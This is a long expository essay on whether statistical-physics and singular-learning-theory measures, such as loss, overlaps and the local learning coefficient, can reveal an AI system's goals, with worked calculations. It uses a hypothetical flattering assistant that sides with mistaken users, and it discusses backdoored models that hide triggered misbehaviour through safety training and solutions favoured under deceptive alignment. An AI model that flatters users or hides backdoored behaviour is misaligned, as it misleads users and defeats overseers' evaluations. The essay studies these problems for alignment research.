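# Can macroscopic theories of learning say anything about an AI system's goals?

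## What these theories predict and what alignment needs to know

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Several research traditions try to describe the outcome of training without tracking each weight. One draws on statistical physics, which explains the bulk behaviour of matter from the motion of its molecules. Another is singular learning theory, a framework in Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Both use a few coarse quantities, such as the size of a network's errors, how quickly they shrink as the amount of data grows, and the complexity of the solution that training finds.

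AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their users or makers want. People who work on it need to know what a trained network is trying to bring about and how it would act in situations unlike its training. Researchers disagree about whether the coarse quantities these theories predict can ever carry that information.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Training repeatedly computes the loss on some text, works out which change to each weight would lower it, and moves all the weights slightly in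 that direction. In symbols, each step is θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that very little of the training process is hidden. Whoever runs the training can record every weight at every step. The paper argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because billions of weights interact with one another and with data that nobody knows how to characterize simply.

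Low loss on the training text might only mean that the model has memorized it, so researchers also estimate the generalization error, which is the expected error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A learning curve plots this error against the amount of data or the length of training.

For large models these curves are surprisingly regular. Within a family of similar architectures, test loss follows a power law in the computing power spent, the amount of data and the size of the network. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a simple version for models whose size and data are in the best proportion:

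L = L₀ + c / C^(1/6)

Here C is the amount of compute, c is a constant fitted to the data, and L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose L₀ is 1.7 and a model has a loss of 2.3, which is 0.6 higher (both numbers are invented). The sixth root of 64 is 2, so using 64 times the compute halves that gap to 0.3 and brings the loss to 2.0. Multiplying the compute by 64 again, to 4,096 times the original amount, brings the loss to 1.85.

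Liu and Gore find that this formula fits the Chinchilla and Farseer model families well. It is still unclear how general the formula is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a broad treatment of deep learning theory, presents scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ between experimental regimes. Liu and Gore think that generic features of current models determine the exponents, while the details of the data mainly affect the constants. The more common explanation is that the exponents come from the data, where some skills come up often and most come up rarely, and the model learns the frequent ones first. Simon and colleagues think that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic settings.

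Neither explanation offers much hope of inferring a network's goals from its scaling curve. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of random walks, which have no meaning. Power laws fitted the loss nearly as well as they do for natural language, and in some cases better. If a network trained on random walks improves along the same form of curve as one trained on human writing, we can infer little from that form about what either has learned. We could in principle learn more from the fitted constants, but on Liu and Gore's account these absorb all the details of data and architecture, and it would be hard to separate so many influences using only a handful of numbers.

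### What makes a description macroscopic

The hope that coarse quantities will be enough comes from physics. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. Its pressure is the combined push of their collisions on each unit area of wall, averaged over time. It follows a short law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure P and volume V to the amount of gas n and the temperature T (R is a constant). Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, but it works well for real, finite amounts of gas. Reversing the velocity of every molecule at once would leave the pressure unchanged. An enormous number of detailed states share each value of the pressure, which is why physicists can use one number instead of tracking every molecule.

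A macroscopic observable summarizes a whole network or training run in one or a few numbers. Examples are loss and sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upward around the current weights in the direction where it curves most. Along a direction with curvature s, the loss is roughly ½sw², where w is the distance from the lowest point. With learning rate η, one training step takes w to (1 − ηs)w. Once s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point by more than the last. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which three architectures learned to classify small images, with every step using the whole dataset. In each, sharpness climbed to about 2/η and then hovered there, which is about 100 at a learning rate of 0.02.

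This is a good law because it is simple, partly explained, and easy for anyone to check. But the plateau's height depends on a setting that the engineer chose, so it doesn't help us find out what the network learned.

Pressure is similarly limited. The gas law depends on the number of molecules but not their kind, so equal numbers of helium and nitrogen molecules, in flasks of equal volume at the same temperature, exert the same pressure. But the nitrogen weighs seven times as much, so weight distinguishes the two gases even though it too is a single number for the whole flask. If one macroscopic observable doesn't reflect a fact, that is therefore weak evidence that the others won't either.

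Some facts do depend on fine detail. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, an April 2026 Alignment Forum post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, noted that behaving like a gas is a highly generic property, while a material's fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular specimen. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay on the same paper, gives the best-known example of generic behavior. Magnets and boiling liquids behave alike near their critical points because the differences between them disappear under coarse-graining, the replacement of a detailed description by one with fewer variables. The commenter expects networks to fall along a spectrum between the two extremes. No one yet knows where an AI system's goals would lie on it.

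### What alignment asks

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Loss measures how well a system performs, which is not enough to establish what it is trying to do.

A hypothetical assistant, A, aims to give true answers, while another, B, aims to give answers that the person asking will approve of. Both get 920 out of 1,000 questions right on a test marked by people who know the answers. B does as well as A because these markers approve of true answers. Generalization error concerns new examples from the same distribution, where both aims lead to the same answers, so A and B would tie again on another thousand such questions. But when a user who is convinced of something false asks for confirmation, A corrects the user and B agrees. This is out-of-distribution behaviour,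 meaning what a model does on inputs of a kind that training did not contain, and the test scores could not have predicted the difference.

Underspecification is the standard term for when solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemistry. An engineer can reach a target loss much as a chemist controls a reaction, but unlike the chemist, the engineer does not know in advance exactly what properties the product will have.

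B's disposition is how it would act across a range of situations, including ones it has not met. Its goal content is what it is trying to bring about, as opposed to how well it performs. Testers can measure a disposition, at least in part, by building a situation and counting how often B acts a certain way. They might put 200 mistaken users in front of B and find that it sides with 140 of them, or 70%. They need no theory of what goes on inside B to get this result, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to build. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues more generally that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. It cites experiments on backdoored models, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The hidden behaviour could survive further safety training, and some of that training taught models to hide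 it better.

Identifying B's goal takes a further inference. B might side with mistaken users because it wants approval, wants to avoid arguments, or has something like a habit of agreeing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe how psychologists separate goals from habits in animals. A rat learns to run through a maze to water, and then the experimenter moves the water. If the rat needs only minimal training to stop visiting the old spot, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, because a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge to change behaviour. A similar test for B would be to let it learn that a certain user despises flatterers. If B then starts to contradict that user, it seems to want approval, but if it keeps agreeing, habit is the better guess.

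Abel and Ho also somewhat reduce what a measurement of goal content would have to recover. It would need only the agent's preferences, not the scale of the numbers that express how much the agent values each outcome. In classical decision theory, those numbers have no meaning beyond the preferences they represent. Values of 0, 1 and 3 for three outcomes describe the same preferences as 10, 12 and 16, since doubling every value and adding 10 changes no choice.

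Whether even that is possible depends partly on what a goal is. On the dispositionalist view, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out, having a desire means having the right dispositions, so anyone who knew all of B's dispositions would also know what B desires. In practice, nobody knows them all. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which experiments on behaviour could in principle identify a goal: the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments for the agent, and the agent maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to each new environment. Testers can come close to meeting the conditions on the observer, but those on the agent look much too strong for any current language model.

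*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One difficulty it raises is how finely to divide goals, since wanting to win a tennis match differs slightly from wanting to win it within a certain time. If that conclusion is right, neither coarse quantities nor any other measurement will reveal a system's goals, and we can ask only about its dispositions.

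### Where the disagreement lies

Simon and colleagues call the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics". It would describe coarse aggregate statistics of learning, and it would aim for accurate average-case predictions rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. That preference has served physics well, but it is a problem for safety because rare failures barely change an average. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million, and its loss there is higher by 10, its average loss rises by only 0.00001, which no one would notice.

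Proponents of learning mechanics hope it will help with safety, mostly indirectly. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory identifying the relevant variables would help with oversight and control. They also want to support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network carry out which computations. Learning mechanics could be used to test that field's working assumptions, such as the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal activity, and to explain how the mechanisms form during training. Its proponents concede that the theory will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own.

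They also take up the objection that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters and that a theory like theirs is too low-level to describe it. They reply that deep learning, like nature, needs study at several levels. In their analogy, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it postpones the question about goals. They place goals at the level farthest from their theory, and the connection through mechanistic interpretability is so far a hope. Still, their reply doesn't rule out a macroscopic quantity that reflects a model's goals.

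*Quick Paper Review* finds the physics comparison too generous. It says learning mechanics is not meant as a theory of all of deep learning and offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. It counts one notable practical success, a set of rules for choosing training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. A follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, partly softens this judgment. Earlier work on infinitely wide networks described a limit in which a network's internal features hardly change during training, which is not how real networks learn. Mean-field theory takes the limit differently, so that the features do change. The follow-up credits the mean-field tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still judges a theory of which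 particular features a network learns "far from established". In the comments, the reviewer agreed that the rules for training settings are not by themselves relevant to safety.

The objection seems to describe the research programme correctly, but it is weaker as an argument about macroscopic quantities in general. An auditor can measure the loss or sharpness of one particular network, and that measurement may reveal something that a theory of averages leaves out.

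Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the missing link is inside the network. Patterns in the training data shape the geometry of the loss, which shapes the course of training, which shapes the algorithms the network learns, and those algorithms determine how it behaves in new situations. Current alignment methods, such as further training on chosen examples or on human judgements of a model's answers, act on the data, at the start of this chain. If A and B have equal scores but will behave differently, they already differ internally, and researchers should learn to detect that difference.

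The researchers who insist most on internal structure also use a macroscopic observable. They rely on the mathematics of singular learning theory, whose central measure is the local learning coefficient, a single number for the effective complexity of a solution. They use it to write down the odds that learning favours one solution over another, given the loss and complexity of each. Complexity might separate A from B where loss cannot, though a difference in complexity would not be enough to tell which one is honest.

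In the discussion under the review, the commenter who made the comparison with gases suggested that the search should start from the data. The commenter argued that if sophisticated theories of learning connect so poorly with the most advanced models, the important complexity is probably in their training data. The reviewer was unconvinced and replied that the learner must matter too, since a rock does not generalize from any amount of data.

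Nobody in this dispute claims that test loss can distinguish A from B, but it is less clear whether goal content is absent from every coarse quantity or only from those now in use. A system's goal might be like the kind of gas in a flask, which can't be determined from pressure alone but can be if the gas is also weighed. Or it might be like the positions of the individual molecules, which are lost in any summary of a few numbers. B's 70% complicates this, because it is also a single number about a whole network, and it plainly bears on B's goal. But it measures a disposition, and the testers had to suspect flattery before they could think of counting it.

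## Calculation: how statistical physics predicts generalization error

In one of the oldest models in the physics of learning, a single number records what a network has learned. The network is a perceptron, which has one layer of weights. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the products, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Engel and Van den Broeck, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, call the perceptron the "hydrogen atom" of their field because it is simple enough to analyse in great detail.

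A second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the right answers. The theorist picks its weights, often at random, and never changes them. The student receives random inputs with the teacher's answers and adjusts its own weights until it reproduces those answers, but it has no access to the teacher's weights. The teacher can stand for any rule a perceptron can carry out. Engel and Van den Broeck's example is deciding which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. There are just over a million possible pairs, and in their simulations a few hundred examples were enough to make the student's error small.

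### The angle between two vectors

We can treat each network's weights as a vector in N-dimensional space. Only the vector's direction matters, since doubling every weight doesn't change the network's answers. The two vectors lie in a plane, with an angle θ between them. Both networks' answers depend only on the part of an input that lies in this plane. If inputs have no preferred direction, that part is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane.

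The teacher's answer flips at the line perpendicular to its arrow, and the student's flips at the line perpendicular to its own. These two lines also cross at the angle θ. The networks disagree in two opposite wedges between the lines, each of angle θ. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full circle's 2π, so the chance of disagreement is θ/π, which is the generalization error ε.

The overlap R between teacher T and student S is the cosine of the angle, R = T·S / (|T||S|). Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the same argument to arrive at

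ε = (1/π) arccos R

An overlap of 0 means the arrows are perpendicular and the student does no better than a coin toss. At an overlap of 0.5, the angle is 60° and the error is 0.33. At an overlap of 0.9, the angle is about 26° and the error is 0.14. If each network has a million weights, the formula lets us calculate the error from the overlap alone instead of from two million weights.

### How the overlap grows with the number of examples

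Predicting the overlap before training is harder. The overlap depends on α = P/N, the ratio of training examples to weights. The standard approach is to consider every possible student, discard those that get any training example wrong, and calculate the overlap between a typical remaining student and the teacher. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives a shortcut that can be done by hand.

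Two effects compete. In high dimensions nearly all vectors are almost perpendicular to any given one, and the volume of students at angle θ to the teacher shrinks roughly as (sin θ)^N. With 1,000 weights, students at 60° are rarer than students at 90° by a factor of about 10⁶². But students closer to the teacher are more likely to survive. A student with error ε gets each new example right with probability 1 − ε, and all P of them with probability (1 − ε)^P. The product of the two factors is the volume of surviving students at each error, and its logarithm divided by N is

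ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε)

When N is large, almost all the survivors sit where this expression is greatest. Setting its slope to zero gives α = π(1 − ε) cot(πε), which leads to these values:

| Overlap R | Angle | Error | Examples per weight (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.045 | 21 |

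A student with 1,000 weights would need about 5,600 examples to reach an overlap of 0.9.

The shortcut is not exact, because it averages the surviving volume over all possible training sets, and the few that leave unusually large volumes dominate that average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each example is equally likely to leave 90% or 10% of the volume. After ten examples, the average fraction left is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But a typical training set has five examples of each kind, which leaves about 6 in a million. A real student learns from one training set, so the calculation should use the typical volume, which physicists find by averaging the logarithm of the volume instead.

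*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) studies both the exact treatment and the shortcut, which physicists call the annealed approximation. The shortcut generally gives a learning curve of the wrong shape when no setting of the student's weights can reproduce the rule behind the data. This seriously limits its use for language models, since no one expects them to reproduce exactly the process that generated human writing.

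Physicists do the exact calculation with the replica method. They imagine n copies of the student, all given the same examples, and average over the possible examples. After the averaging, the individual weights matter only through two kinds of overlap, r between a student and the teacher (the R above) and q between two students. Lucibello and Malatesta do this for weights that can only be +1 or −1, which replaces a sum over 2^N possible students with a search for the best values of a few numbers. The last step takes n to zero, which makes no literal sense for a number of copies, and the method's results went unproven for a long time. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proved a formula for the lowest error a perceptron can achieve, and the formula agrees with the replica predictions.

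The exact calculation also predicts that, with weights of ±1, the error declines smoothly until there are about 1.245 examples per weight and then jumps to zero, because only the teacher still fits all the examples. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found jumps of this kind in perceptrons with discrete weights, by both calculation and simulation.

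### What the learning curve leaves out

The overlap is a macroscopic observable that provides the kind of information alignment needs. If it is near 1, the student has learned this teacher's rule rather than another. But it provides this information only because the theorist defined it using the teacher's weights.

The teacher's weights cancel partway through Lucibello and Malatesta's calculation of the learning curve, so every teacher of this kind produces the same curve. They point out that a teacher with every weight equal to +1 would have given the same result.

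An observer could still tell from the curve which learning rule the student had used, but not which teacher it had copied. *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 2018) compares three rules for adjusting the weights after each example. Once the student has seen many examples, giving it 100 times as many reduces the error by a factor of 10 under the Hebbian rule, less than 5 under Rosenblatt's rule, and 100 under the Adatron rule.

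An experimenter can even find the student's error without having the teacher. Lucibello and Malatesta show that q equals r when the student's assumptions about how the data arose are correct, so two students picked at random from those that fit the data resemble each other as much as each resembles the teacher. An experimenter could compare two such students, find an overlap of 0.9, and conclude that both have an error of about 0.14. This would show how closely they match the teacher, but the overlap would be 0.9 whatever the teacher's rule was. In a perceptron, the experimenter could learn the rule by reading all N of the student's weights, but nobody knows how to do this in a large network.

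### Two teachers that agree in training

Error and overlap are tied together only because random inputs test every weight equally. Kinzel describes experiments in which the inputs did not, and accurate prediction was not a sign that the student had found the teacher's weights. A teacher perceptron generated a sequence of numbers from its own past outputs, and a student learned to predict the next number. When the sequence was nearly periodic, the student could predict it well far into the future, but its overlap with the teacher quickly reached a value well below 1, then rose slowly, and was still not 1 after a million training steps per weight. When the sequence was chaotic, the student recovered the teacher's weights almost exactly, but its predictions more than a few steps ahead were no better than guesses.

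A milder version of this happens when a perceptron learns to rank numbers. Engel and Van den Broeck note that the weights for the first three digits of each number are enough to rank 15/16 of all pairs correctly, and the perceptron learns these first. The weights for the last digits matter only when the two numbers are nearly equal. Such pairs are rare, so the perceptron learns these weights slowly.

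In the extreme case, some weights never affect the output during training. Suppose each input has two blocks and there are two teachers, A = (u, v) and B = (u, −v), where u and v are vectors of equal length. If the second block is zero in every training example, both teachers' outputs depend only on u, so they agree on every training example.

A student that learns (u, 0) makes no training errors. Its overlap with each teacher is |u|² / (|u| × √2|u|), or 0.71, so its error against each is 0.25 on inputs that vary in both blocks. The teachers are perpendicular to each other, so they disagree on half of these inputs. For example, if each block is a single number and u = v = 1, then on the input (1, 2) teacher A computes 1 + 2 = 3 and outputs +1, while teacher B computes 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs −1.

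More training of the same kind would not help, because the rules that Kinzel compares change each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights in the second block keep their initial values. A student whose second block starts at zero can end as (u, 0), and one whose second block happens to start at v can end as a copy of teacher A.

The teachers are like the honest assistant and the approval-seeking one, and the second block represents conversations with users who are convinced of something false. Reversing the signs in the second block turns a copy of teacher A into a copy of teacher B without changing any answers to the kind of inputs used in training, so no measurement of those answers can distinguish the two copies.

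Some single numbers reveal part of what training left open. The weight vector of either copy is 1.41 times as long as (u, 0), so its length would show that the student had something in the second block, but not whether it was v or −v. Comparing students with one another also helps. Suppose many students have learned u, and each has a random vector as long as v in its second block. In high dimensions, two of these students typically have an overlap of 0.5 and disagree on a third of full inputs. An engineer who noticed this would know, without having either teacher for comparison, that the training data had left something important undetermined. To notice it, the engineer would have to test the students on inputs unlike the training data or compare their weights directly.

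We can identify a copy of either teacher from its overlaps with both. A copy of A, for example, has an overlap of 1 with A and 0 with B. But this works only if somebody has thought of the right teachers. Suppose a student has copied C = (u, w), where w is as long as v and perpendicular to it. Its overlap with both A and B is 0.5, so we could tell from those two measurements that it had copied neither A nor B, but not that it had copied C.

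### Which memory a network recalls

A Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, separates the two kinds of quantity in another way. It has N neurons, each in the state +1 or −1, and each neuron keeps updating its state in response to the combined influence of the others. The designer stores memories, which are patterns of N such values, by setting the connection strengths. If the network starts in a damaged version of one memory, it usually settles into the complete one.

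For each stored memory there is an overlap m, the average over all neurons of the neuron's state times the value stored for it. It is 1 when the network is exactly in that memory and near 0 when the two are unrelated. The network also has an energy, which can only stay level or fall as it settles. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives it as

E = −(N/2) × (the sum of m² over all stored memories)

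Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and three memories, and the small overlaps that arise by chance are ignored. When the network recalls any one memory, its overlap is 1 with that memory and 0 with the other two, and its energy is −500. Reversing every neuron changes the overlap of 1 to −1 but leaves the energy unchanged, because the formula squares the overlaps. A blend in which each neuron takes the majority value of the three memories has an overlap of 0.5 with each and an energy of −375. We can therefore use the energy to tell clean recall from a blend, but not to tell which memory was recalled.

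If the designer had stored one memory more strongly than the rest, it would have a lower energy, and an observer with a list of each memory's energy could recognize it that way. Individual connections are not a good alternative, because each mixes contributions from every memory, and *Memory as an Energy Landscape* stresses that none contains a readable copy. The overlaps are the right quantities to look at, but computing them requires the stored patterns.

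### Deeper networks

Perceptrons have no internal layers to form their own features, so they may be a poor guide to modern networks. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses networks with several layers, each about as wide as the input, that learn from roughly as many examples as they have weights. Its order parameters include overlaps between the student's and teacher's weights in each layer.

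The theory predicts two phases. With limited data, the student learns combinations of the teacher's features without separating them, and none of its neurons lines up with a particular neuron in the teacher. The student still outperforms standard methods that rely on fixed features. Past a critical amount of data, individual neurons begin to align with the teacher's, starting with those that most affect the teacher's output, and earlier layers align before later ones. For some teachers, the tested training algorithms got stuck in the first phase. As with Kinzel's periodic sequences, a student can perform well without finding the teacher's weights.

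Theorists still supply the reference by hand, drawing the teacher's weights at random and giving the student the same architecture. Barbier and colleagues argue that results for a teacher network should apply broadly because neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. That is a fair defence of their predictions about error, but it doesn't help us find a system's goal, because we don't know the weights of the network that would represent that goal.

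A model closer to language has the same limitation. In *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026) study a student that reads a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector, and predicts a token from a fixed vocabulary. The teacher is again random and favours no direction, but they find that the best possible student first learns the directions in which the vocabulary's vectors vary most. The data therefore determine what the student learns first, and in the two-teacher example the data do not vary at all in the direction of the second block.

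Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, asks which features of the data a network uses and whether they fit the proper way of thinking about a problem. In one example, the target depends on a single direction in the input, and Ringel reduces the first layer's weights to two numbers, their spread along that direction and their spread across it. Here too, the theorist chose the direction. Ringel also doubts that such calculations can be done for real tasks. If a few easily solved equations gave the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, people could skip the training, which seems too good to be true. Ringel hopes that simple models share general features with real networks.

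This objection applies to predicting what a real network will learn. Engineers could still train the network and then measure an overlap, but they would need something to measure it against. To find a language model's overlap with honesty in the perceptron's sense, they would need the weights of an honest version of the same model, and if they had those they could use that version instead. Ringel suggests a possible substitute by comparing the theory's order parameters with the features that Anthropic researchers extracted from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Both are weighted combinations of neurons, but the researchers found theirs inside a trained model instead of choosing them in advance. Somebody still has to work out what each feature represents, and a feature that becomes active when a conversation turns to flattery is not necessarily evidence that the model aims to flatter.

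## Calculation: how singular learning theory chooses between solutions

Singular learning theory describes each solution a network could learn by two numbers, its loss and its effective complexity. We can use these to calculate which solution is more probable after a given number of training examples. This doesn't require a teacher network, whereas an overlap identifies what a student has learned only if we already have the teacher's weights.

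### Many weights, one function

If a network has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both turn x into 6x, so no test of the outputs could distinguish them. Larger networks have many more redundancies of this kind. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes, and neither does changing the weights going into a neuron whose output nothing else uses.

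Statisticians call a model regular if no two settings of its weights give the same predictions and every small change in the weights measurably changes those predictions. All other models are singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes neural networks as prime examples of singular models.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sees this as a problem for alignment. In many classical models each parameter has a definite role, so a statistician can look at its value to find out why the model gave a certain answer. The parameters of a singular model have no definite role, and Watanabe writes that even after checking them "we cannot examine whether the model's learning is subject to the designer's intention".

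Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote this remark at the start of their discussion of underspecification, which involves different functions. Watanabe was writing about a slightly different case, in which networks with different weights compute the same function and so behave identically in every situation.

The original point is therefore narrower than it looks as an epigraph. In the two-weight network, we learn nothing useful from *a* alone, but the product *ab* determines everything the network does. Using *ab* means treating all the weight settings that compute the same function as a single point. Watanabe thinks this doesn't solve the problem in general, because the resulting space usually has infinitely many dimensions around a singular point. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will read a designer's intention from individual weights, but it doesn't rule out reading it from quantities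 computed from them.

### Complexity as volume

The most important of these quantities measures how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it roughly follows a power law (in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor):

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau and colleagues illustrate it with two losses that each depend on two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and halving ε halves the area. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving ε still leaves about 84% of the area. The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε halves. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that it needs few extra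 bits for each halving.

A regular model with d weights has an LLC of d/2, so each weight contributes 1/2. Redundancy lowers the LLC. If the two-weight network should output 6x, the loss rises when the weights move off the curve ab = 6 but not when they move along it. Only one direction changes the loss, so the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the LLC for networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. A hidden neuron with d input weights and p output weights has only d + p − 1 effective weights, because increasing the input weights and decreasing the output weights can leave the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged. With K hidden neurons, the LLC of a typical solution is K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as the network is not too wide. For 14 inputs, 7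 outputs and 10 hidden neurons, this gives 100, compared with 105 for a regular model with the same 210 weights. The gap can be much larger in deep networks. Watanabe notes that after training, the loss usually curves in far fewer directions than there are weights.

The LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how we write down the weights, whereas sharpness can change a great deal. For example, if the loss is ½sw², quadrupling the curvature s halves the volume at every ε but leaves the exponent, which is the LLC, at 1/2.

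### The odds between two solutions

Singular learning theory treats learning as Bayesian updating, which turns a prior distribution over weights into a posterior distribution given the data. The posterior probability of each setting of the weights is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them.

We can estimate the share of a whole region around a solution. Weights whose loss exceeds the best in the region by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential factor makes them negligible. The rest have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each contributes about e^(−nL), where L is now the loss at the solution itself. The region's posterior weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this weight is the free energy F, and lower values mean that the posterior favours the region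 more:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this expansion to compare a simple solution with a complex one that fits the data better. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is the free energy of the complex one minus that of the simple one:

log-odds = n(L_complex − L_simple) + (λ_complex − λ_simple) log n

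Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its LLC is lower by 20. Then the log-odds are −0.01n + 20 log n.

| Examples n | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | +138 | +128 | simple |
| 10,000 | −100 | +184 | +84 | simple |
| 19,000 | −190 | +197 | +7 | simple |
| 19,800 | −198 | +198 | about 0 | neither |
| 21,000 | −210 | +199 | −11 | complex |
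| 30,000 | −300 | +206 | −94 | complex |

The two terms balance when n / log n = 20/0.01 = 2,000, at about 19,800 examples. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as its logarithm, so the better-fitting solution is always favored once n is large enough. The switch is abrupt. At 19,000 examples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 21,000 they are about 57,000 to 1 against it. The omitted terms would not move the switch much. If they added 10 to the log-odds for the simple solution, the switch would come about 1,100 examples later.

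Watanabe lists such jumps as a further problem for alignment, because they make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong. If an engineer checked the solution favoured at 19,000 examples but the final dataset had 21,000, they would have checked the wrong solution.

Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, though, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find the weights the posterior favours. But they point to experiments in which small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to solve regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated LLC, then settled on a memorizing solution with a higher one, much as the posterior would shift as the amount of data grew.

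In grokking, the order is reversed, and a network memorizes its training examples long before it learns a rule that works on new ones. Cullen and colleagues find that the general rule has the lower LLC. The amount of data, n, stays constant and both solutions fit it almost perfectly, so the posterior favours the general rule from the start and the formula can't explain the delay. They warn against treating training time as if it were n. On their account, the LLC ranks the solutions, and training dynamics determine when the network moves from one to another.

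### Swapping the labels

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the simple solution misaligned and the complex one aligned. They argue that human values involve many particular rules and exceptions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data could need fewer effective weights than real compliance. Similar considerations appear in arguments about deceptive alignment. With these labels, the example is worrying because the posterior favours the misaligned solution until there are nearly 19,800 training examples, even though the aligned one fits better.

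But the honest assistant A could easily be the simpler of the two, because the approval-seeking assistant B has to work out both what is true and what each user wants to hear. Suppose A's LLC is 20 lower than B's, and its loss is 0.01 higher because a few of the people who marked the training answers rewarded flattery. The posterior would then favour A up to about 19,800 examples and B after that, so the extra data would do the harm.

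Every number in the table is the same in both versions because the formula doesn't use the labels. Once we have described two solutions and found their losses and LLCs, we can calculate which one the posterior favours, but we can't use the calculation to find out what either one is trying to do.

If A and B fit the training data equally well, the loss term disappears and only the complexity term is left. With a difference of 20 in the LLC, the log-odds in favor of the simpler assistant are about 198 at 19,800 examples. More data of the same kind would raise them further, whether or not the simpler assistant was the honest one.

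Sometimes the complexity term is zero too. The perceptron teachers (u, v) and (u, −v) give the same output on every training example because the second block of each training input is zero. A student's training loss doesn't depend on its second block, so copies of the two teachers have the same loss and the same LLC. Both terms then contribute nothing to the log-odds, however much data there is, and the choice between the copies depends only on the prior.

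### Simple to refine or simple to describe

It is tempting to guess which solution has the lower LLC by asking which is easier to describe. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't justify this step. The post's main example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of the form

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

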